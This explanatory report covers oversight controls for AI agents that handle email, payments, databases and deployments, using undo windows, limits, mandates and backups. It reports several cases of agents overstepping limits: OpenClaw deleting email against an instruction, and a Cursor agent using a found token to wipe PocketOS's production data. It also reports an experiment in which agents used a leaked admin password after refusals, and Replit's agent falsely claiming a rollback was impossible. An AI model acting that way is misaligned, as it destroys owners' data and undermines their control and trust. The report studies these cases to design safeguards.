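Recall works after delivery. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the system tries for up to 24 hours to delete the original from recipients' mailboxes. By default it deletes even messages that recipients have read, although the text in an older Outlook dialog box wrongly limits recall to unread ones. It can't delete copies that a recipient forwarded by hand or that went outside the organisation automatically. Administrators can set the maximum age of a recallable message from five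 minutes to ten years, and the default is 365 days (Neowin, *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*).

According to a reply in the comments on Microsoft's Exchange blog, 98% of the millions of email recalls made each day succeed. Success here means the message was deleted, but colleagues who opened a salary list before the recall still know what everyone earns.

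Until 2026, recall worked only within the sender's organisation. Microsoft has since extended it to other organisations that use its email service, with a rollout due to finish in September. Topedia's *Cross-tenant Message Recall in Exchange Online* explains that the receiving organisation has to switch the feature on and add the sender's organisation to a list that is empty by default. A company could arrange this with its regular auditors, but not with a stranger whose address the agent mistyped.

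The company can then only send a correction, which can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo a disclosure. A stranger who was emailed somebody's tax return may agree to delete it, but he has already seen it, and the company can't check whether he deleted it. Under the GDPR, the company must normally report a breach of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless harm is unlikely.

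### A thousand external messages a month

Suppose an accountancy firm's agent sends 1,000 external messages a month. Of these, 900 arrange meetings and contain little beyond names and times, and the other 100 carry clients' tax papers. The firm decides it can accept 25 wrong scheduling notes a month, but only one misdirected set of tax papers a year.

If 2% of the scheduling notes are wrong, the agent makes 18 such mistakes a month. That is within the limit, so nobody has to check individual notes. The firm can monitor how many recipients reply to question a time. If the error rate doubles, 36 notes a month will be wrong and the firm will need to act. Clients can usually sort out a wrong time themselves, though a note sent an hour before the meeting leaves them little time to do so.

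The tax papers are harder. If the agent sends 1% of them to the wrong person, that is one a month, or 12 a year. The undo window is zero, so later review can't lower this number. To get down to one a year, the firm must catch about 92% (1 − 1/12) of these errors before sending. That is slightly more than the 90% the firm should assume for even a well-supported reviewer if it hasn't tested the catch rate.

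The firm should therefore change the design first. Software can take the address from the client's record and refuse any other that the agent proposes. If this prevents three-quarters of the mistakes, three remain each year, mostly cases where the agent attached another client's papers, and the required catch rate falls to about 67%. The approval prompt can target that mistake by showing the name on the attachment beside the recipient's name.

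At two minutes each, 100 approvals take three hours and 20 minutes a month. Approving all 1,000 messages would take over 33 hours. The reviewer would see nine harmless messages for every one that needed her attention, which would very likely make her worse at catching the mistakes that matter.

This arrangement depends on sorting the messages correctly. The agent shouldn't do the sorting, because an agent that has attached the wrong file may also misdescribe it. A crude rule, such as holding every message with an attachment, is safer. Suppose the rule still misses ten of the 100 sensitive messages, perhaps because the agent pasted the figures into the text. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the mistakes in the held messages then catches 81% overall, which leaves about 0.6 mistakes a year, within the limit. A reviewer who recognises only 70% catches 63%, and the firm slightly exceeds the limit.

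The firm could also stop attaching tax papers and instead send a link to a page where the client has to log in. A wrong recipient then couldn't open the papers, and the firm could disable the link when it finds the mistake. This is probably the best solution if clients will put up with the login.

Counting messages can hide the size of a mistake. One message with 400 clients in the Cc field counts as one error in the firm's statistics, but it gives each client the addresses of the other 399. A cap of one external recipient per message prevents this, and a person can send the occasional newsletter.

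### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to ask first. People run OpenClaw on their own computers to handle email, calendars and similar chores. Yue's post about the incident drew close to ten million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* in Fortune (Ahmed, 2026).

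Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the director asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of working memory replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter version. By her account, the agent lost her instruction in the process.

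Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it by instant message to stop. She eventually ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. A speaker at a technology conference later said that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, but Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The cause is not fully settled. Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but she acknowledged that she might have missed something.

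Her safeguard was a sentence in the agent's memory, so it could work only while the sentence stayed there. A limit in the email system would have worked regardless of what the agent remembered. Gmail, for example, offers outside software separate permissions for reading messages and for changing them, and requires a broader one for permanent deletion. With read-only permission, the agent could have written her a list of suggestions, which was all she had asked for, but its attempts to delete anything would have failed.

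If she had wanted the agent to delete messages after she approved them, software outside the agent could have held each batch until she approved it. If the email system had accepted only 20 deletions an hour, the agent could have deleted at most 20 messages in the few minutes she took to run to the computer. A control on her phone that withdrew the agent's access to the mailbox would have let her stop the deletions without running to the computer.

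Afterwards the agent apologised and told her it had saved a hard rule to get explicit approval in future, the same kind of safeguard that had just failed.

Yue's test inbox misled her because it was too small to trigger compaction. She called relying on it a "rookie mistake", but it is an easy one to make. Testing an agent on 50 messages doesn't show how it will handle a full mailbox, so a company should also test it on a copy of one, where a mass deletion does no harm.

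For the accountancy firm, the assessment of email comes out like this:

| Action | Undo window | Residual risk | Sufficient mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | Nothing to undo until information leaves | Low if limits on sending hold | Continuous monitoring |
| Draft a message | Until somebody sends it | Low | Continuous monitoring, since a person sends the draft |
| Send a routine message to a colleague | Until the colleague relies on it | Low | Continuous monitoring |
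| Send confidential information to a colleague | Until somebody reads it, possibly seconds | Moderate to high | Approval before sending |
| Send a scheduling note outside | Usually until shortly before the meeting | 18 wrong a month, limit 25 | Continuous monitoring |
| Send tax papers outside | None | 3 misdirected a year after the address check, limit 1 | Approval before sending |
| Move a message to the bin | 30 days in Gmail | Low if the agent can't empty the bin | Weekly retrospective review |
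| Delete a message permanently | None without another copy | High | None; withhold the permission |

### How long a payment can be undone

The legal deadline for asking for a payment back can fall long after the payer has lost a good chance of recovering the money. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive sets the basic rules. The European Payments Council's scheme rules add detail for euro direct debits and transfers, and Visa and Mastercard set their own rules for card disputes.

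| Method | What the payer can do | Time limit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Dispute the payment through the bank that issued the card | Usually up to 120 days | The payer needs an accepted reason, such as goods that never arrived |
| Direct debit (core scheme) | Get a refund without giving a reason | Eight weeks, or 13 months if the payer never authorised it | The payer may still owe the debt |
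| Bank transfer | Ask the bank to request the money back | Up to 13 months for a wrong amount or account | The recipient generally has to agree |
| Instant transfer | The same | The same | The recipient can spend the money within seconds |

Direct debits leave the most time to catch a mistake, because the company can claim a refund within eight weeks. If an agent signs the company up for an unwanted subscription, an employee who reads the bank statement once a month will find the payment in time. This doesn't apply to the separate business-to-business scheme, under which a company has no right to a refund of a debit it authorised.

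Card disputes protect a buyer when the seller is at fault, so they don't protect a company from its own agent's mistakes. If the agent orders 40 desks instead of four and the seller delivers 40, the seller has done nothing wrong, and the company depends on the seller's returns policy. Card disputes don't help the furniture shop with a mistaken refund either, because only the cardholder can dispute a payment, and here the cardholder is the customer who received the money.

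A bank transfer is normally final once the bank has received the order. If the company gave the wrong account number, the banks have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but recovery isn't guaranteed. An honest recipient may return it in a week, but a fraudster will already have moved it elsewhere. The company should therefore treat the undo window of a completed transfer as zero in the timing test, however many months it has to file a request.

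Instant transfers in euros reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before the payment goes out. This check can catch a wrong account but not a wrong amount, and a business that submits payments in batches can opt out of it. If an agent makes the payments, the company has to make sure that a mismatch stops the payment, because the agent may dismiss the warning as routine.

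### Using a payment date to create an undo window

The Directive makes one useful exception to the finality of transfers. A payer who schedules a payment for a later date can cancel the order until the end of the business day before that date.

Suppose a company sets its agent to date every supplier payment two business days ahead, and a reviewer starts reading the log at nine each business day. If the agent enters an order just after she starts on Monday, the bank will pay it on Wednesday. She finds the order by ten on Tuesday, decides by noon and has the afternoon to cancel it. If the agent enters an order on Friday, the bank will not pay it until Tuesday, so she can cancel it on Monday. The company should check its bank's cut-off time and try a cancellation before relying on this.

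Suppliers who give 30 days to pay won't notice a two-day delay. The payment software should set the payment date, because the method fails if the agent can choose it. The agent may decide that an overdue invoice is urgent and skip the delay. Card payments allow a similar delay when a seller reserves an amount first and collects it later, but the seller controls how long it lasts.

### Limits, and payments that slip under them

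A company can limit how much its agent pays, whom it pays, or both. A list of approved accounts stops the agent from paying an invented supplier, if the agent can't edit the list. The risk comes when a supplier appears to change its bank details, because a fraudster can send an invoice with a new account number. An employee should confirm the change by calling a number the company already had, not the one on the invoice.

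Payment limits are easy to set, but an agent can get round them by accident. Suppose the company requires approval for any payment above €1,000. A supplier asks for a €4,500 invoice to be paid in instalments, and the agent makes five payments of €900, none of which needs approval. An attacker who has hijacked the agent could split payments deliberately to avoid approval.

To close it, the company adds two totals. A payment also needs approval if it would take the amount sent to one supplier above €2,000 in 24 hours, or the amount sent to all suppliers above €12,000. Suppose a fault then makes the agent attempt 50 payments of €900 on a day with no other payments:

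| Rules in force | Leaves without approval if all go to one supplier | Leaves without approval if spread over 25 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 per payment | €45,000 | €45,000 |
| Also €2,000 per supplier in 24 hours | €1,800 | €45,000 |
| Also €12,000 in total in 24 hours | €1,800 | €11,700 |

The 24 hours should be counted back from each new payment. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send €11,700 just before and €11,700 just after. Even a rolling total misses slow losses, such as two payments of €900 to one supplier every working day, which come to about €36,000 a month. A monthly total would catch those, but it is better to match each payment to an order that the warehouse has confirmed receiving, because that would also catch a wrong payment of €50.

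Daily spending limits have to leave room for ordinary business. If the agent makes about 27 small payments a day averaging €300, it normally spends about €8,100 a day. A limit of €8,000 would then trigger approval prompts on most days, and staff would soon approve them without looking.

### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies are now building such limits into payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its login standards, explains that a mandate starts as "open", listing the user's conditions, and becomes "closed" once it covers a specific purchase at a fixed price.

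With AP2, a user who is present sees the final purchase and approves it, which is real-time oversight. If she isn't present, she approves conditions in advance, and the agent then approves any purchase that meets them.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification include a range for the amount, a list of allowed sellers, a window of dates, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The sample mandate permits up to $200 at one seller and expires after an hour, and the agent uses it for a $199 purchase. Parties outside the agent, such as the card network and the seller's payment processor, verify the mandate, so the limit would still apply if the agent forgot its instructions, as Yue's did.

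To check the budget, the verifier adds the new payment to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate. With a budget of $1,000, five payments of $180 pass and a sixth fails. This catches split payments, but only if every verifier works from the same running total. Suppose the agent has spent $900 and two sellers each request $80 at the same moment. If both checks use the $900 total, both payments pass and the agent ends up spending $1,060. The software should reserve the money before it approves the payment.

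Card networks have the same difficulty, since a bank that sees one valid purchase can't tell whether it breaks a monthly limit. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The card still works for a purchase that exceeds the limit, and the shop has done nothing wrong. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for a shared record of what the consumer authorised and how that authorisation has been used. The consultation closed on 30 September, and adoption is voluntary.

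Even a valid mandate can contain a setup mistake. AP2's specification defines the limit on a single payment in cents but uses 100.50 as an example, and it gives no unit for the total budget. A developer who assumes cents and enters 100000 for a $1,000 budget might create a $100,000 budget instead. The easiest test is to attempt a payment just above the intended limit and see whether it fails.

These systems are new and still changing. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance to develop as an open standard, together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which creates evidence of what a user approved. Version 0.2 of AP2, released at the time of the donation, added support for payments without a person present. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports an effort to make competing protocols work together, and PYMNTS (2026),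 in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, expects that no single one will win. A company that adopts one today should also keep its own limits at the bank.

In September 2026, Mastercard launched a simpler product, a virtual card for agents that lets the cardholder cap spending, restrict the sellers or require approval before checkout. In *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, Sataua (2026) asked the company who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions. Mastercard pointed to the record of what the cardholder had authorised, but didn't specify who would bear the loss. The article also cites a survey, commissioned by a payments company, in which only 7% of American and British fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy under conditions they had set without asking for their approval.

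### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Many companies require two or more people to approve large payments. If each approver misses one mistake in ten, independently of the others, two approvers together miss one in 100 and three miss one in 1,000. But in August 2020, in a case that involved no AI, three people working on a payment at Citibank all missed the same mistake, which was worth almost $900 million.

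Citibank handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. For technical reasons, staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal account. Redirecting the principal required changing three settings, but staff changed only one, so the bank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money on top of the interest.

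One contractor entered the payment, a second checked it and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three believed that the one setting was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway. A third person's check adds very little when everyone has the same wrong idea of how the system works.

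Comparing the payment with the interest due would have helped, because the payment was more than 100 times that amount. A list of approved recipients wouldn't have helped, since the money went to the right lenders. A second check is more independent if the second approver works out the amount from the invoice or loan agreement and types it in without seeing what the first person entered. The software then blocks the payment if the two figures differ.

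Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021, a federal judge in New York ruled that they could, because a creditor can sometimes keep a mistaken payment of a debt it is owed. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, partly because the loan wasn't due until 2023. Citibank could afford to spend 25 months trying to recover the money, but a smaller company in the same position might have gone bankrupt long before it won.

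### Choosing a mode for each payment

A purely financial loss like Citibank's may fall outside the risks that the AI Act addresses, but a firm can still apply the same test to its own money. Nannini and colleagues do class an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and a wrongly stopped welfare payment can leave a family without food.

Suppose the company's agent makes 600 supplier payments a month, and 0.5% are wrong. Of the 540 payments up to €1,000, 2.7 a month are wrong, at an average cost of €300 each. If the company recovers nothing, it loses about €810 a month. This is below the €1,000 it has decided to accept, so monitoring is enough with the limits described above in place.

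The other 60 payments a month are larger and include 3.6 mistakes a year. If the company will accept one uncaught mistake a year, it needs to catch about 72% of them. Checking each payment for five minutes takes an employee five hours a month. If payments are dated two business days ahead, she can check them after the agent enters the order, provided that somebody covers for her when she is ill. If the company uses instant transfers, she has to approve each payment before it is sent. A single wrong payment above €20,000 could do the company serious damage, so the agent only prepares those, and two employees make the payment.

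| Action | Undo window | Residual risk | Sufficient mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment up to €1,000 | Until the end of the business day before payment, if dated ahead | About €810 a month, limit €1,000 | Continuous monitoring, with daily and monthly totals |
| Transfer of €1,000 to €20,000, dated two business days ahead | Until the end of the business day before payment | 3.6 mistakes a year, limit 1 | Retrospective review of every order each working day |
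| Instant transfer of €1,000 to €20,000 | Effectively none | 3.6 mistakes a year, limit 1 | Approval before payment |
| Any payment above €20,000 | None that the company can rely on | One mistake could be ruinous | None; the agent prepares it and two people pay |
| Direct debit under the core scheme | Eight weeks | Low | Monthly retrospective review of the bank statement |
| Card purchase under a signed mandate | Depends on the seller, or up to about 120 days with grounds for a dispute | No more than the mandate's budget | Continuous monitoring if the company can afford to lose the budget, otherwise approval |

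## Database changes and code deployment

A company mostly decides for itself how long it has to undo a change to a database or software, by choosing which copies to keep and how quickly the change reaches users. It has less control over payments, where banks and card networks largely set the time limit.

### Four ways to undo a database change

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the furniture shop's agent is moving an order from one customer's account to another and the second step fails, the database undoes the first. The agent can also choose to cancel a transaction until it commits, at which point the changes become permanent. Transactions protect against technical failures, but most commit within a fraction of a second, so they do little against an agent that is confidently wrong.

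Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data. Anyone with access can restore the record until somebody purges it. Soft deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites a value instead of deleting the record.

A backup is a copy of the database at a particular time. Point-in-time recovery adds a log of every later change, so staff can restore a backup and replay the log up to just before a mistake.

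*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that databases differ in how many of these protections they provide by default. In PostgreSQL, an agent can delete a table inside a transaction and then cancel the deletion, but MySQL commits the deletion at once. Cassandra saves a copy of a table before deleting it, and ClickHouse normally keeps a deleted table for eight minutes. The inventory therefore needs to list which database the agent uses as well as what it can delete.

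### Restoring a backup after a day

Suppose the shop asks its agent to tidy the customer database, and at 10:40 on Tuesday the agent overwrites 3,000 delivery addresses with wrong ones. The shop makes a backup every hour, takes 30 orders an hour around the clock, and needs four hours to restore a backup. An employee finds the error at 10:40 on Wednesday and starts the repair at once, so the reaction time is 28 hours. She has three options:

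| Repair | Valid orders lost from the database | Time the shop is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore Tuesday's 10:00 backup over the live database | 740 | 4 hours |
| Use point-in-time recovery to return to just before 10:40 | 720 | 4 hours |
| Restore into a second database and copy back only the old addresses | None | None |

The 10:00 backup lacks the 20 orders that customers placed before the mistake and the 720 they placed during the following day. Point-in-time recovery restores the 20 but not the 720, because it returns the whole database to Tuesday morning. The shop might re-enter the missing orders from its payment records and confirmation emails. Closing for four hours also loses about 120 orders.

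Copying back only the addresses avoids these losses but takes more care. If 60 customers have corrected their own addresses since Tuesday, the employee has to keep the corrections.

All three options require a backup from before the mistake. If the shop keeps its hourly backups for only 24 hours, it would have deleted the 10:00 copy 40 minutes before she found the error, and every remaining backup would contain the wrong addresses. Keeping backups for 30 days would solve this. But restoring a backup cannot bring back furniture already sent to the wrong town or customer data the agent has already emailed to somebody.

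When Kaya and colleagues ran 22 scripted mistakes on four databases, a basic backup recovered all the protected records. However, they made the backup just before the mistakes, with no valid changes in between, so the test didn't include the shop's hardest problem, which is keeping such changes. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore. After restoring a database, staff should therefore check who has access to it.

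### What narrower permissions prevent

Kaya and colleagues also gave live agents tasks that contained hazards, such as freeing disk space or summarising notes with a hidden instruction to delete orders. They compared default access with restricted access that mostly followed the database makers' advice. On PostgreSQL, agents permanently lost original records in 21 of 432 trials with either kind of access. The restrictions stopped agents from deleting tables but let them delete rows. In six of 36 trials of the disk-space task, agents that were denied permission to empty or delete a table then deleted rows from it.

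On Valkey, the restrictions blocked the commands that had emptied whole databases, and the number of trials that lost original records fell from 48 to zero. The test's layout had made some of those mistakes unusually easy. Still, the contrast suggests that a company should limit the effect it fears. Against mass deletion, for example, a cap on how many rows the agent can change in an hour is better than a ban on one command.

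An agent may also get around its own permissions. In the experiment, an ordinary table contained an administrator's password. The password appeared in the results of 106 trials with restricted access, and agents used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had refused a request. They usually used it to make a change that the task had asked for. The agents ran on small models, so these rates may not apply to stronger ones, but an agent running on a much stronger model did something similar in April 2026.

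### The PocketOS case

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, a key that gives software access to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

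PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane wrote in his post about the incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the company had no idea the token could also delete volumes. The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's account at Railway, its hosting provider.

Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but later did, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware. In the meantime, PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

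In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS has all its data again. He explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers that haven't set up their own. PocketOS couldn't use its ordinary backups when it needed them. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, while Crane reported them deleted.

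### Which measure would have worked

**Delayed deletion** would probably have been the most useful. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Crane began receiving texts about failing systems soon after the deletion, so he could have reversed it well within 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface and to the deletion of backups.

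**Separate backups** did work, but slowly, and the copy that saved PocketOS belonged to Railway, so PocketOS couldn't have counted on it. When another customer lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A company needs a backup that its agent's credentials can't reach, preferably with another provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a third-party backup saved the fund after Google Cloud deleted its systems in 2024, while copies in another Google region did not.

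The company should also practise restoring the backup. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups recovered only part of the data.

Narrower credentials could have prevented the deletion, but the type of limit matters. Abdelwahab says that tokens can cover an account, a workspace or a project, and that project tokens can be limited to a single environment. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS needed this token to manage domains for its services. If those services were live, the token would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the volume. The safest option would have been a token that allowed only domain changes, stored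 where the agent couldn't read it.

An approval prompt could have stopped the deletion if the person reading it had understood the command. The command identified the volume by a long string of letters and digits, and nothing showed that the volume held live customer data. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands even when the danger was clear. A better prompt would have come from Railway, named the database and shown when customers had last used it. Railway would have had to send that prompt to a person, because an agent with full access might have confirmed its own request.

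PocketOS should therefore have removed the token's permission to delete volumes, kept a separate backup and used a provider that delayed deletions. It then wouldn't have had to rely on somebody interpreting a command correctly within a few seconds.

### Comparison with Replit

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the production database of an application belonging to the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The deleted data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to an incident record cited in *SNARE* (2026), a paper on overeager coding agents.

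Replit's agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data. At PocketOS, it was the provider, not the agent, that initially gave bad news about recovery. In both cases, somebody needed to test whether a restore would work before giving up on the data.

Kaya and colleagues compare these cases with one at DataTalks.Club, where a coding agent deleted a database and its automated snapshots in February 2026. Amazon's support staff recovered the data from an internal snapshot. In all three cases, instructions failed to protect the data, and a copy or function that the agent could not access saved it. Kaya and colleagues' experiment also shows why backup location matters. In more than half of the trials with permanent losses under default access, the only protected records lost were in a backup stored beside the live data.

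### Choosing a mode for database changes

Suppose the shop's agent makes 5,000 single-record changes a month and 0.2% of them are wrong. That makes 10 mistakes, and the shop has decided it can accept 15, so continuous monitoring is enough.

The agent also makes 20 bulk changes a month to addresses or prices. If 2% are wrong, the shop can expect 4.8 bad changes a year. It will accept one a year, so it has to catch about 79% of them (1 − 1/4.8). A daily review would come too late for an address that the warehouse uses the same afternoon, so the shop needs to approve bulk changes before the agent makes them.

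A database transaction can show the reviewer what a change would do before she approves it. The software runs the change inside a transaction, counts the affected records, collects a few examples and then cancels the transaction. For example, the reviewer sees that 3,000 addresses will change and what ten of them look like before and after. If she approves, the software runs the change again and commits it only if the count still matches. Twenty approvals a month, at five minutes each, take less than two hours.

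| Action | Undo window | Residual risk | Sufficient mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Nothing to undo until the data leaves | Low if limits on sending hold | Continuous monitoring |
| Change one record, with the old value saved | Until somebody relies on the new value | 10 wrong a month, limit 15 | Continuous monitoring |
| Soft-delete a record | 30 days in this shop | Low if the agent can't purge it | Weekly retrospective review |
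| Change internal product notes in bulk | As long as the shop keeps a clean backup | Low | Daily retrospective review |
| Change addresses or prices in bulk | Until the warehouse or a customer relies on them | 4.8 wrong a year, limit 1 | Approval before the change commits |
| Delete a table or a whole database | Any deletion delay; after that, only a separate backup helps | One mistake could stop the business | None; withhold the permission |
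| Delete backups | None without another copy | High | None; withhold the permission |

### Four controls on deploying code

Deployment puts a new version of software into live use, and agents now do much of it. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), the hosting company Vercel reported about six million deployments a day in June 2026. Coding agents triggered more than half of them, up from less than 3% six months earlier. The totals include previews that ordinary users never see.

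The earliest control is review before merging, in which a colleague must read and approve a proposed change before it joins the shared code. This can catch a misunderstood task or a password left in a file, but it is less useful for faults that appear only under real traffic. In a survey cited by paddo, 94% of 200 engineering leaders rated AI-written code better than human-written code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents traceable to AI-written code. The survey didn't follow individual changes from review to failure, so it can't show that AI caused the increase.

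In a staged release, only a small share of users get the new version at first. Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts with a single machine and takes most of a week to reach everyone.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version of the software if measurements such as the error rate become too bad. Stripe, a payments company, released its payment software 5,978 times in a year, and its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases. Stripe hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

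A feature switch lets a company install new code without turning it on. Staff can later turn the feature off without releasing another version, but only if somebody built the switch beforehand.

### How much exposure a staged release prevents

Suppose a service has a million users and a new version contains a fault. Multiplying the number of users by the time they have the faulty version gives the exposure in user-hours:

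| Release | Users exposed | Time before rollback | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000 user-hours |
| Everyone at once | 1,000,000 | 30 minutes | 500,000 user-hours |
| Everyone at once, with a faster response | 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 50,000 user-hours |

The staged release reduces exposure by a factor of 100 if rollback takes equally long in both cases. A company that releases to everyone may notice the fault sooner because more people complain, but it would have to withdraw the version within 18 seconds to limit exposure to the same 5,000 user-hours.

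User-hours are a reasonable measure when the harm stops once the fault is fixed, as with a page that loads slowly. If the fault permanently deletes each user's photographs on first use, the number of users affected matters more. A three-minute release to everyone could then harm far more people than a half-hour release to 1% of users.

A small first stage can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of the first 10,000 users will experience it. Even if one does, a single error probably won't trigger a rollback. A full release to a million users would then affect about 100 people.

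Some faults stay hidden much longer than any practical deployment stage would last. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 caused by a fix released in July. The fix had been in use worldwide for more than three months, but its bug appeared only under a certain type of load. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved in the outage.

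### What rollback can't restore

Rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code has already done. If a faulty version records prices in cents instead of euros for half an hour, the wrong prices stay in the database after the rollback. Sometimes the old version can't run because the new one deleted a database column that the old one needs. Paddo recommends adding the new column first and keeping the old one until the company is sure it won't need to roll back.

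A rollback also cannot undo the leak of a secret. If a new version displays a password on a public page, the company has to replace the password as well as remove the page.

A rollback may not reach the affected devices. In a case that didn't involve an AI agent, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

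The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value when it had received only 20. The program runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and often crashed it again at every restart. Many machines didn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the update file by hand, and encrypted disks often also required a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days after it withdrew the update.

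CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but it sent files of threat-detection settings, like the one that caused the crashes, to everyone at once. If it had first sent that file to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the problem would have been obvious within minutes. It has since started releasing these files in stages. A company should include changes to settings in its agent's inventory, because they can do as much damage as new code and often bypass the controls on code.

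### Outages linked to coding agents at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. It is one of the best-documented cases involving a coding agent, because both the press and the company have described its cause. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

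Amazon instead blames user error, saying a misconfigured role gave the wrong access and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

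Both accounts can be true, because an agent may choose a destructive action that a misconfigured role then allows. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. In either case, a role without permission to delete it would have blocked the action. Amazon has also introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. An approval prompt for agents wouldn't have helped, because a person carried out the action.

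Disagreements like these make broad estimates hard to interpret. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code. Organisations may count the same incident differently, depending on whether they blame the code, the permissions or the person. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) also points out that the much bigger AWS failure of October 2025 came from a defect in ordinary automation rather than AI.

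### When staged release is enough

Suppose a coding agent makes 200 ordinary releases a month to a service with a million users, and 5% of them, or ten, contain a fault. The company can accept 100,000 user-hours of faulty service a month. If every release went to all users at once and each faulty one was rolled back after 30 minutes, the faults would cause five million user-hours of faulty service a month.

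The company instead releases to 1% of users for 30 minutes, then to 10% for another 30, and then to everyone. If monitoring catches nine of the ten faults at the 1% stage, those nine cause 45,000 user-hours. The tenth causes 5,000 at the first stage and 50,000 at the second, where monitoring catches it. The total is 100,000, which just meets the limit. Without the 10% stage, the tenth fault would reach everyone and cause 500,000 user-hours alone.

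This calculation works only if the harm is small for each user, appears quickly and ends when the company withdraws the code. Software outside the agent's control also has to determine when a release advances or rolls back.

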